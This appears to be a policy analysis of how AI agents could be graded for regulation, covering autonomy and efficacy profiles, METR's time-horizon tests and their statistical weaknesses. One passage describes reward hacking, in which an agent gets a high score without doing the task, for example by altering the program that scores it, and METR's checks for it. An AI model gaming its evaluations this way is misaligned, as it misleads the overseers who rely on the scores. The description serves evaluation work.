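AlphaGo played Go better than any human, yet it has the lowest efficacy of the four because it could affect only the board. ChatGPT-3.5 could not act online, but it affected the world through the people who read its answers, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it E.2. They rate Claude 3.5 E.3 because it could also operate a computer and call other programs directly. Waymo's car changes the traffic around it in ways nobody can undo, and it has to balance safety, speed and passenger comfort. The car scores highest on autonomy and efficacy, but below both language models on generality, because all its tasks are part of driving.

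Measuring "how agentic" systems are on a single scale would require ranking the car against Claude 3.5. The profiles let a regulator see where each system is stronger without deciding which is more agentic overall.

### The profile of the invoice agent

Version 1 of the invoice agent does everything alone except decide on payments, which fits A.3. Version 2 also decides on payments for invoices under €500, which fits A.4. The scale therefore separates two agents that Feng and colleagues would both place at L4.

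That result depends on what "can" means in the definitions. An A.4 system "can" perform all tasks alone in certain circumstances. If "can" refers to what the scaffold allows, the two versions have different levels. If it refers to ability, both are A.4, because they share a model that could make small payments alone. Lassiter and Bent see a similar problem. They count this scale among those that rely on capability measures, and cite Feng and colleagues' argument that such measures are not enough to establish autonomy.

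The agent has one bank account and a few actions, so its impact is constrained, which gives its row for efficacy. In version 1, every payment goes through an employee, so the environment is mediated and the efficacy grade is E.2.

Version 2 is harder to place because none of the columns fits. Its small payments have no human intermediary, so the environment is not mediated. A bank transfer involves no tangible object, so it is not physical as defined. It is not simulated either, because the supplier receives real money. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that environments differ in how long changes last, whether anyone can reverse them and what they mean for other people. By those criteria, an unapproved payment is closest to the physical column, which gives E.3. A stricter assessor might insist on tangible objects and leave the grade at E.2.

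This gap affects many other agents, since deleting a database or publishing a web page is also direct, digital and real. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain why efficacy matters by contrasting a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions, but the second adviser has no obvious column. A fourth column for direct digital action would help, but assessors would still have to consider reversibility, because restoring a file from a backup is much easier than recovering money from a fraudster.

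The other two grades are the same for both versions. When an invoice doesn't match the order, the agent breaks the job into the subgoals of explaining the difference, correcting the record and preparing the payment. This fits GC.3, although an assessor who saw only one goal with a long sequence of steps could choose GC.2. All the agent's tasks are part of processing invoices, so it gets G.2, even if the underlying model could also write poetry.

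Version 1's full profile is A.3, E.2, GC.3 and G.2, and version 2's is A.4, E.3, GC.3 and G.2. The firm changed only the approval step for small payments, but two grades rose because the matrix defines a mediated environment by the presence of a human, which overlaps with autonomy. A regulator who treated the two increases as independent warnings would count the same change twice.

The firm could also raise efficacy without changing autonomy. If it let version 1 pay wages too, still with approval, an assessor might raise the agent's impact from constrained to intermediate. Version 1's efficacy would then be E.3 because it has access to more money, while version 2's is E.3 because it acts without needing approval. A register of agents would therefore be more useful if it recorded the row and column as well as the grade.

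The grade on each dimension informs a different kind of rule. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent at A.1, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Higher efficacy calls for stronger safety measures and impact assessments. As goals become more complex, evaluators need better tools to check whether the agent is pursuing the right aim, because comparing outputs with instructions is no longer enough. Generality helps determine whether rules for one sector are enough. Version 2 would need live monitoring of payments under rules written for finance, but not the broader duties that a general assistant might need.

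### Bent's five dimensions

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, first tests whether a system is an agent. To qualify, a system must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a representation of its surroundings between interactions. Simple chatbots fail this test, so ChatGPT-3.5, which has a profile in the other framework, would probably not count as an agent.

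The third requirement could exclude systems that regulators care about. Suppose the invoice agent remembers nothing from one invoice to the next. Under a strict reading of Bent's test, it would not be an agent, although it could still empty the account.

Systems that pass the test receive a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions of "agenticness". Environmental interaction covers how flexibly a system perceives and acts. Goal-directed behaviour covers the goals it can manage. Learning and adaptation covers how it improves with experience. Autonomy covers how well it operates without constant guidance, including how it handles errors. Temporal coherence, which Bent added to dimensions from earlier frameworks, covers how well it maintains memory and consistency over time.

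Bent grades a robot vacuum cleaner at threshold level for environmental interaction and goals because it has simple sensors and one purpose. It reaches intermediate level for temporal coherence because it stores maps and its cleaning history, and for autonomy because it can return to its charger when the battery runs low. It is weakest on learning. A personal assistant that books travel and makes calls is at threshold level for learning and intermediate level for everything else.

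The assistant has intermediate autonomy on Bent's scale, even though its user must confirm significant decisions. Both versions of the invoice agent fit that description, so the scale would probably not separate them. Its three levels leave little room for fine distinctions. An agent can also get a higher grade for recovering better from errors, even if the human approval it needs stays the same. This mixes capability with autonomy, as those terms were used for the invoice agent.

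The frameworks also treat the environment differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assess how much an agent can change its environment and how much that matters, while Bent assesses how sophisticated the agent's actions are. An agent whose only action is to send €5 million to a fixed account would be at threshold level on Bent's scale. Measuring sophistication suits Bent's main purpose of helping researchers describe and compare systems, but a regulator would need a separate measure of possible harm.

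*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses a different set of dimensions: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. It proposes measuring them from representations inside the model. Only independent operation corresponds closely to a dimension in both of the other frameworks. No set of dimensions has become standard, so a legislature that wrote one into a statute would be choosing among several proposals.

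### Matching the dimensions to tests

In 2025 Bent offered qualitative grades and said the field still needed robust quantitative metrics. In September 2026 Lassiter and Bent grouped existing metrics by the five dimensions in a survey and on a public website, the Agent Compendium. They plan to keep the website current with an AI tool that flags new papers for the research team to review.

| Dimension | Example of a measure | What it records |
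|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Fault robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Learning and adaptation | Calibration | How closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Autonomy | Human intervention rate | How often a supervisor has to approve, reverse or correct something |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Multi-step task resilience | Share of multi-step tasks in which the agent recovers from initial errors |
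| Temporal coherence | Coherence deviation | Distance between the system's internal state and a reference state |

Suppose the invoice agent processes 95% of invoices correctly on a normal day and 76% when the bank's server keeps timing out. Its fault robustness is then 76 ÷ 95, or 0.8. A regulator could repeat the test next year and compare the results, which would be difficult with a label such as "intermediate".

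But the collection does not yet turn test results into profiles. Although some of the metrics have pass marks, Lassiter and Bent set no scores at which an agent would move from one of Bent's levels to the next. Some of the measures also fit their dimensions loosely. Many of those under learning and adaptation concern cost, planning or predictability. A measure closer to learning appears under goal-directed behaviour: how much an agent improves after seeing a few examples. An index of skill with tools appears under two dimensions, so one good result could raise an agent's rating on both.

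Lassiter and Bent identify several missing tests. They call for benchmarks of state awareness and memory, which are central to temporal coherence. Robots and other agents that move through space lack navigation metrics that work for every model, and nobody has published a way to compare how often agents make spatial errors, such as describing an impossible layout. Lassiter and Bent also found no test of how much an agent with a mixed design relies on planning rather than immediate reactions.

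Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base most of their generality grades on how many tasks an agent has mastered, but, as Lassiter and Bent point out, they never define mastery. This is the most important gap for agentic profiles. The invoice agent may have mastered its job if mastery means getting 80% of invoices right, but may not even qualify for G.1 if it means 99.9%. Lassiter and Bent suggest borrowing from behavioural research, where mastery usually combines a level of accuracy with how often the learner reaches it. A regulator could require 99% accuracy on three separate batches of invoices. It would still have to choose the figure, and a sensible figure for invoices might be far too low for prescriptions.

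### Why the grades cannot be added up

Adding the four grades into a single score can hide important differences between systems. Version 1 of the invoice agent would get 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 10, the same as ChatGPT-3.5, although the invoice agent prepares bank payments and ChatGPT-3.5 only writes text.

The grades are ordinal, so they give an order but no distances. A.4 is more autonomous than A.3, but the definitions do not establish that the step from A.3 to A.4 is as large as the step from A.1 to A.2, or that it is comparable with any step in generality. An agent's total score therefore depends on how the grades are numbered, which is arbitrary. With the published numbers, Waymo scores 14 and Claude 3.5 scores 13. If the generality grades were numbered 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 instead, their order would be the same, but Claude 3.5 would score 15 and rank above Waymo.

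Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not add the four grades together. They draw each profile as a four-sided figure, but comparing the areas of those figures is much the same mistake as adding the grades. The objection to adding grades applies more strongly to the efficacy matrix, because its rule adds a rank for impact to a rank for environment.

A law can use the grades without any arithmetic. It could apply a duty to every agent graded at least A.4 and at least E.3, which would cover version 2 and Waymo but not version 1 or Claude 3.5. A regulator can also rank version 2 above version 1, since it is higher on two dimensions and equal on the others. Claude 3.5 and Waymo can't be ranked this way, so a regulator that wanted to rank them would have to decide openly which dimension matters more.

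### Whether assessors agree

If a legal duty depends on a grade, assessors working independently need to reach the same one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded their examples themselves, and some of their grades are open to dispute. They give AlphaGo A.3 for autonomy because people had to start and end its games and deal with technical problems. But AlphaGo chose every move alone once a game had begun, so it also fits A.4, the grade for systems that perform all tasks alone in certain circumstances.

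Research on other rating systems shows how large such differences can be. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated work tasks by how far current AI could automate them and how much human involvement they needed. At least two experts rated each task, and further reviews limited how far their ratings could differ. Agreement was still only moderate, at 0.539 for automation and 0.511 for human involvement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

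*AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for agents, gives more detail about where disagreement comes from. Panels of judges rated agents from dossiers of evidence. When a new panel reassessed an agent from the same dossier, the overall level matched in 8 of 8 cases. When both the panel and the dossier changed, it matched in only 11 of 22. The first group is small, but the contrast suggests that the choice of evidence strongly affects the overall level.

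The panels agreed much more closely on individual ratings than on overall levels. Where both panels in the 22 pairs had rated a capability, they agreed exactly 84% of the time and were almost never more than one grade apart. More than half of the differences arose because one assessment left a capability unrated. Small differences can still change the overall level when it depends on passing particular requirements. A regulator could reduce the problem by specifying which documents and test results every assessor must see.

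The assessor's interests matter too. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), one person rated six systems, including one they had developed, on seven dimensions. The paper discloses this conflict and explains for every rating why the system did not earn the next level up. These explanations let others challenge each rating, though they don't make the ratings independent. Empirical evidence like this is rare in the field. Raji and Bashir label only one of the 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agentic AI in their review as empirical.

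### When an agent needs a new profile

A profile describes an agent in one set-up, so it can change while the model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call profiles "dynamic" for this reason. Access to outside knowledge can raise goal complexity, and so can memory, because it lets an agent carry out plans over longer periods. Efficacy can rise sharply when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users, even if the agent does nothing new for each user.

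They ask when such changes turn one agent into another but do not settle the question. In practice, they suggest reassessing agents regularly in each deployment, but a fixed schedule alone would leave gaps. If the firm had its agent graded every January and gave it access to the payroll account in February, the register would be wrong for eleven months. Regulators could avoid this by making profiles lapse, as autonomy certificates do, when an agent gains a tool or moves to a new environment, and also when it gains a permission or loses an approval step.

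The dimensions may also change. Bent answers the objection that five dimensions are too few by saying that researchers can add more as AI develops. Adding dimensions keeps the framework relevant, but it is harder to compare an agent's grades over time if it is graded on five dimensions one year and six the next. A regulator that wanted a stable record would have to keep the old dimensions when adding new ones.

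## Measuring capability by the length of tasks an agent can complete

Agentic profiles depend on assessors' judgement, and assessors can disagree about what an agent has mastered. A test leaves less room for disagreement. The best-known test of agents' capability comes from METR, the non-profit that Feng and colleagues suggested as a possible certifier. It measures an agent's time horizon in hours and minutes. This is the length of task at which the agent should succeed with a stated probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert four hours.

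METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies this choice on the grounds that agents seem to struggle more with stringing together many actions than with any single step, so longer tasks test what they are worst at. The time a task takes humans also predicted the results well. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded at the shortest tasks and did worse as the tasks got longer.

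For a regulator, measuring task length in hours has an advantage over a percentage score. A score of 90% is of little use once every new model gets 90%, and scores on a harder replacement test can't be compared directly with the old ones. METR can add longer tasks and still report the result in hours. That would suit a long-lasting rule, provided that an hour on the new tasks is as hard as an hour on the old ones.

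### How METR runs the test

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of its measurements, describes the procedure. METR first chooses tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems; HCAST, a broader set of software tasks; and a group of shorter software tasks. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

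A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them in an hour. By the same rule, an agent that processes 300 invoices that would each take a bookkeeper six minutes has completed a six-minute task 300 times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

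METR then pays professionals in the relevant field, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people finish a task in one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8, or two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task's quality.

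METR next sets up the agent by combining the model with a scaffold. It tries the agent on a small set of practice tasks, changing the scaffold or fixing faults unrelated to the model's ability. Evaluators call this elicitation, which means setting up a model so that a test shows the best it can do. METR scores the agent on a separate set of tasks to avoid tuning it to the tasks that determine its result. The agent attempts each of these scored tasks six times, within limits on time and on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

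Before calculating anything, METR checks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task, for example by altering the program that scores it. Keyword searches and language models flag suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR corrects the scores where necessary. It also checks that the agent did not fail just because it ran out of tokens. The roughly 1,000 runs could finish in a day, but the process usually takes at least one or two weeks because the equipment breaks down or a task needs fixing.

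### From test results to hours

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of how often the agent succeeded. It fits a logistic curve, which slopes from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success at a task that takes a human expert time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are to base 2, so each doubling of task length raises its logarithm by 1. When t equals h, the expression in the inner brackets is 0, exp(0) is 1, and the chance of success is 1/2.

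Take an invented agent with h = 4 hours and b = 0.6.

| Time a human expert needs | Doublings below (−) or above (+) the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | −2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | +1 | 35% |
| 16 hours | +2 | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length t at which p(t) = 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by b, which is 0.6, gives 2.31 doublings between t and h. The 80% horizon is therefore four hours divided by 2^2.31 (about 5), or about 48 minutes.

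An agent with the same 50% horizon but a steeper curve, with b = 1.2, would have an 80% horizon of about one hour and 48 minutes. A regulator who saw only the 50% figure could not tell the two agents apart. Real agents have been closer to the shallow curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, as two hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a b of about 0.56.

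Even an 80% success rate is far too low for many uses, such as making payments. On the invented curve, the 99% horizon is only 71 seconds, but METR does not publish 99% horizons for real models. Estimating them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The curve is also an approximation, since it assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes this assumption.

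METR also publishes an interval around each horizon. It repeatedly draws random samples of tasks and runs, recalculates the horizon for each sample, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A four-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than humans at the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly. An agent with a short time horizon could also run for a week processing invoices that would each take a person six minutes.

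Nobody approves the agent's steps during METR's test, so the horizon measures capability, not autonomy or authority. It would therefore not distinguish between the two versions of the invoice agent.

An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can do a day's work in an office. METR's experts start each task without background knowledge, much like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might finish in a fraction of the time, so METR's human times are probably longer than the same work would take in an ordinary job. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

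Time horizons also vary by field. METR found similar exponential growth in fields other than software, but from different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent that can complete programming tasks that take a person four hours may be limited to tasks that take a person minutes in another field. A regulator of payment agents would therefore need a suite of bookkeeping tasks and data on how long bookkeepers take to complete them.

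OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that its models did less well on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a comparison by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated that the 80% success horizon for real work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. METR never presented its chart as a measure of office work, so these ratios don't mean its measurements were wrong, but they do show the risk of using a horizon from one kind of task to regulate another.

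Even within METR's suite, a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task can mean that an agent always passes half of such tasks and always fails the rest, or that it passes each of them half the time. GPT-5 was between these extremes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could trust it completely with some two-hour tasks, but could not tell which ones from the horizon alone.

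### The first trend and the larger suite

METR published its first results in March 2025. It found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of 56 minutes. Steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

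In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks that had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were too easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

METR then tested 14 models again. The table gives results for five of them, in minutes, with the 95% interval in brackets.

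| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% under the new suite and GPT-4's fell by 35%, although the models were the same. Most of these changes came from the different tasks and from chance, and the new figures are generally within the old intervals. That is reassuring for a researcher, but it would be less so for a company with a legal duty that begins at three hours, because GPT-5 would have been exempt under the original suite and covered under the new one. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with one of the method's inventors, gave Opus 4.5's horizon as four hours and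 50 minutes at the start of January. By the end of the month it was five hours and 20 minutes. A statute that used time horizons would have to name the edition of the suite as well as the number of hours.

The growth rate also changed, because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the new one. It also depends on the starting year, and is 89 days on the new suite for models released since 2024. Doubling every 131 days means roughly sevenfold growth in a year, while doubling every 89 days means about seventeenfold. For the full period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days on the new suite, although METR reused the oldest models' original results instead of retesting them.

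At the same time, METR switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To check how much the set-up matters, it ran five models on the original tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, where o3's horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, got slightly better performance from those models. On the new suite, the two systems gave nearly the same results for the three models METR tried. The scaffold seems to have mattered less here than in the early coding test that Liu cites, but METR was comparing two competent set-ups, whereas that test compared a loop with no loop.

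### The 16-hour ceiling

A test becomes saturated when the best systems pass it so often that it no longer tells them apart. METR's suite was nearly saturated within weeks of being enlarged. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks used in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, and called for much longer ones.

Suppose, with b = 0.6 again, that an evaluator wants to know whether an agent's horizon is 16 hours or 32. One-hour tasks hardly help, because the agent would pass 92% of them if its horizon were 16 hours and 95% if it were 32. Sixteen-hour tasks are more useful, since the corresponding pass rates are 50% and 65%. But if the suite contains only ten tasks of that length, the expected difference is between five passes and six or seven, which could easily be due to luck. With 200 such tasks, the evaluator would expect 100 passes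 or about 130, and could be fairly sure which horizon was right.

The uncertainty also grows more above the estimate than below it. An agent's failures at medium-length tasks show that its horizon can't be very long, while its successes show that it can't be very short. As agents improve, the failures disappear. If an agent passed every task in the suite, the results would be compatible with any horizon above a certain length.

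This had begun to happen with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 5.5 times the estimate, compared with 2.3 times for Opus 4.5 on the same suite. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra concludes that the suite could barely distinguish capability levels in this range.

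Based on the main estimates, a law that imposed extra duties on agents with a horizon of eight hours or more would have covered Opus 4.6 and exempted Opus 4.5, but both models' intervals include eight hours. A rule that required the whole interval to be above the threshold would have exempted both models, while a rule that required only part of it to be above the threshold would have covered both. The second rule is safer, but with a saturated test it would cover more and more models whose real horizon is below eight hours, because their intervals are so wide.

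On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. A regulator could still have used the suite to show that a model had passed an eight-hour threshold by a wide margin, but not to rank the strongest models or enforce a 30-hour threshold. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

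### The November 2026 update

METR released its next update on 20 November 2026, with tasks far longer than those in the earlier suites. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as evidence about how much models could speed up AI research. According to press reports that Faisal cites, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of the best models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and that models remain weaker where the work requires judgement.

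A rough calculation supports the new doubling time. Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes on the January suite, and a 40-hour working week is 2,400 minutes, which is 7.5 times as long. That is 2.9 doublings in the 11 months between METR's first measurement of Opus 4.5 and the November update, so each doubling would have taken about 3.8 months. The two suites contain different tasks, so the close match may be partly luck.

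The evidence suggests that horizons have grown faster in recent years than they did on average between 2019 and 2025. The doubling times of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months do not show that progress has sped up at every step, because they come from different suites and may cover different periods. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than in the January trend for models since 2023 but longer than in the January trend for models since 2024.

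At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold a year. In January 2026, before joining METR, Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours, the length of a working week. By early March, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative.

Growth at this rate also makes the choice between the 50% and 80% horizons important. Suppose a law applies to agents with a horizon of 40 hours but does not specify the success rate. With b = 0.6, an agent that reaches 40 hours at 80% has a 50% horizon of about 200 hours. The difference is 2.31 doublings, or about eight months at the current rate. A legislator who chose 80% because it sounded stricter would delay the duty by that long.

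### What longer tasks cost

To keep measuring the best agents, METR needs tasks that they often fail, and these are expensive to build. Each task has to be a single piece of work that doesn't split into independent parts, with complete instructions and a result that a program can score. The designers also have to find loopholes before an agent does. Even short tasks needed a lot of repair. METR removed or revised 68 of its original 170 tasks (40%) within ten months of publishing its first results.

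Timing human experts on long tasks is expensive. Suppose an evaluator pays three experts $100 an hour each to attempt a 40-hour task. Timing one task costs $12,000, and timing 30 costs $360,000. The evaluator must also pay an expert who gives up after 35 hours, even though METR's method uses only the times of successful attempts. If agents' time horizons grow tenfold in a year, the evaluator will need 400-hour tasks by the end of that year. Each attempt will take an expert ten weeks, and three attempts will cost $120,000. During those ten weeks, the best agents' horizon will grow by more than half.

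METR has mostly relied on estimates instead. In the January suite, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too. Estimating saves a great deal of money, but errors in the estimates carry over to the result. If experts guess that the longest tasks take 40 hours when they take 20, an agent whose horizon depends on those tasks will appear to have twice the horizon it has. A consistent error affects the growth rate much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon, but a legal threshold would have to use the model's horizon.

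A regulator would also have to decide who pays for the tasks and keeps them up to date. METR says it has limited capacity and can't promise to test every important model. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A voluntary research programme can leave such gaps, but a law that based duties on time horizons would need a measurement for every model it might cover. It would need that measurement before release if the duties applied from the first day.

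## What a capability score leaves uncertain

METR's estimate of a model's time horizon can change long after the model was tested. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 320 minutes in January 2026 and 293 minutes by August, after METR corrected a statistical error in March.

This revision is small, but critics have raised larger doubts about the statistics, the scale, the conditions of the test and how well its tasks match real work. Most of these doubts apply to other capability scores too, but time horizons have attracted more scrutiny, partly because METR publishes its data.

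### The curve behind the number

The error affected the slope of the curve that METR fits to each model's results. Until 3 March 2026, as METR explained later that month, its calculation penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

A shallower curve makes strong models look more capable. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, and the suite has few longer tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its curve falls to 50% at about five hours; with a slope of 0.5, it does so at nearly seven. For a weak model that passes only 20% of one-hour tasks, the shallower curve shortens the horizon from 12 minutes to nine. The penalty therefore exaggerated the gap between old and new models.

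Failures on very easy tasks cause a similar distortion. Under a steep curve, such failures would be almost impossible, so a few of them make the fitted curve shallower. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed record was better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates, because both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers.

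METR also fitted other curves to the same results. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of two. Most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but the lower values generally stayed within the published intervals.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder by the same amount. They used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but for shorter and longer tasks it rose roughly as METR assumes. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

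Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did, mainly for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two sets of curves are nearly the same, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. But they warn that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch or a steep one. METR's November suite extends into that range, where raising a model's horizon from 40 hours to 400 might take a small improvement in capability or a very large one.

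### How long the tasks take people

The curve also depends on how long each task takes people, which METR knows only roughly. It calculated that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks, because tasks whose length has been overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. That would inflate the horizons of the best models.

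Failed attempts by people have the opposite effect. If one expert finishes a task in four hours and another gives up after ten, METR records four hours. ErnestScribbler's analysis of 29 November 2026, which found that doubling times were steadier than horizons, counted the failures as well, and the horizons rose.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty on steep slopes | Down by up to 20% for recent models | METR |
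| Use another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models | METR |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | Down by 10–15% for recent models | METR |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Down by roughly 25–40% for Opus 4.6, but very uncertain | METR |
| Count failed human attempts | Up by 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |

The effects overlap, so nobody can add them up to find the true horizon. A consistent error in the human times hardly affects the doubling time, but one that varied with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, who finish sooner than a typical professional. If it did, the longest tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR recorded, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

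In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin suspects the reverse, that human times would fall most on long tasks if people with the right expertise did them, and that real growth is therefore slower. Witkin also rejects the human times altogether. METR's first study had about three successful timings per task, mostly from people its staff knew professionally. METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR holds that its bonuses push the times towards a lower bound.

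The pay scheme alone does not show whether people gained by working slowly. By Witkin's account, the fastest person on a task earned a bonus equal to the full hourly rate multiplied by the average time. At $80 an hour and an average of four hours, the bonus is $320. Taking an extra hour earns $80, so it raises expected pay only if it lowers the chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points.

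Witkin has stronger evidence from METR's own comparisons. On problems in METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were five to 18 times faster than the outsiders METR hired and timed. An agent that does five "human hours" of work for a company may therefore save its experienced staff less than one hour. METR also watched recordings of 50 timed attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The length of such a task is therefore a poor guide to how hard the work is, which may help explain the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

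Witkin's other concern is that models may have seen some of the answers in their training data, because many of the tasks are public. METR checked this by leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons moved by no more than 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time and Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at problems of this type. Even if so, a handful of tasks added almost five hours to its horizon.

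### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Even if everyone agreed on the horizons, a regulator might still want to know whether one model is twice as capable as another, or whether progress has sped up. Answering either question requires a scale with equal units, like Celsius, where a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units.

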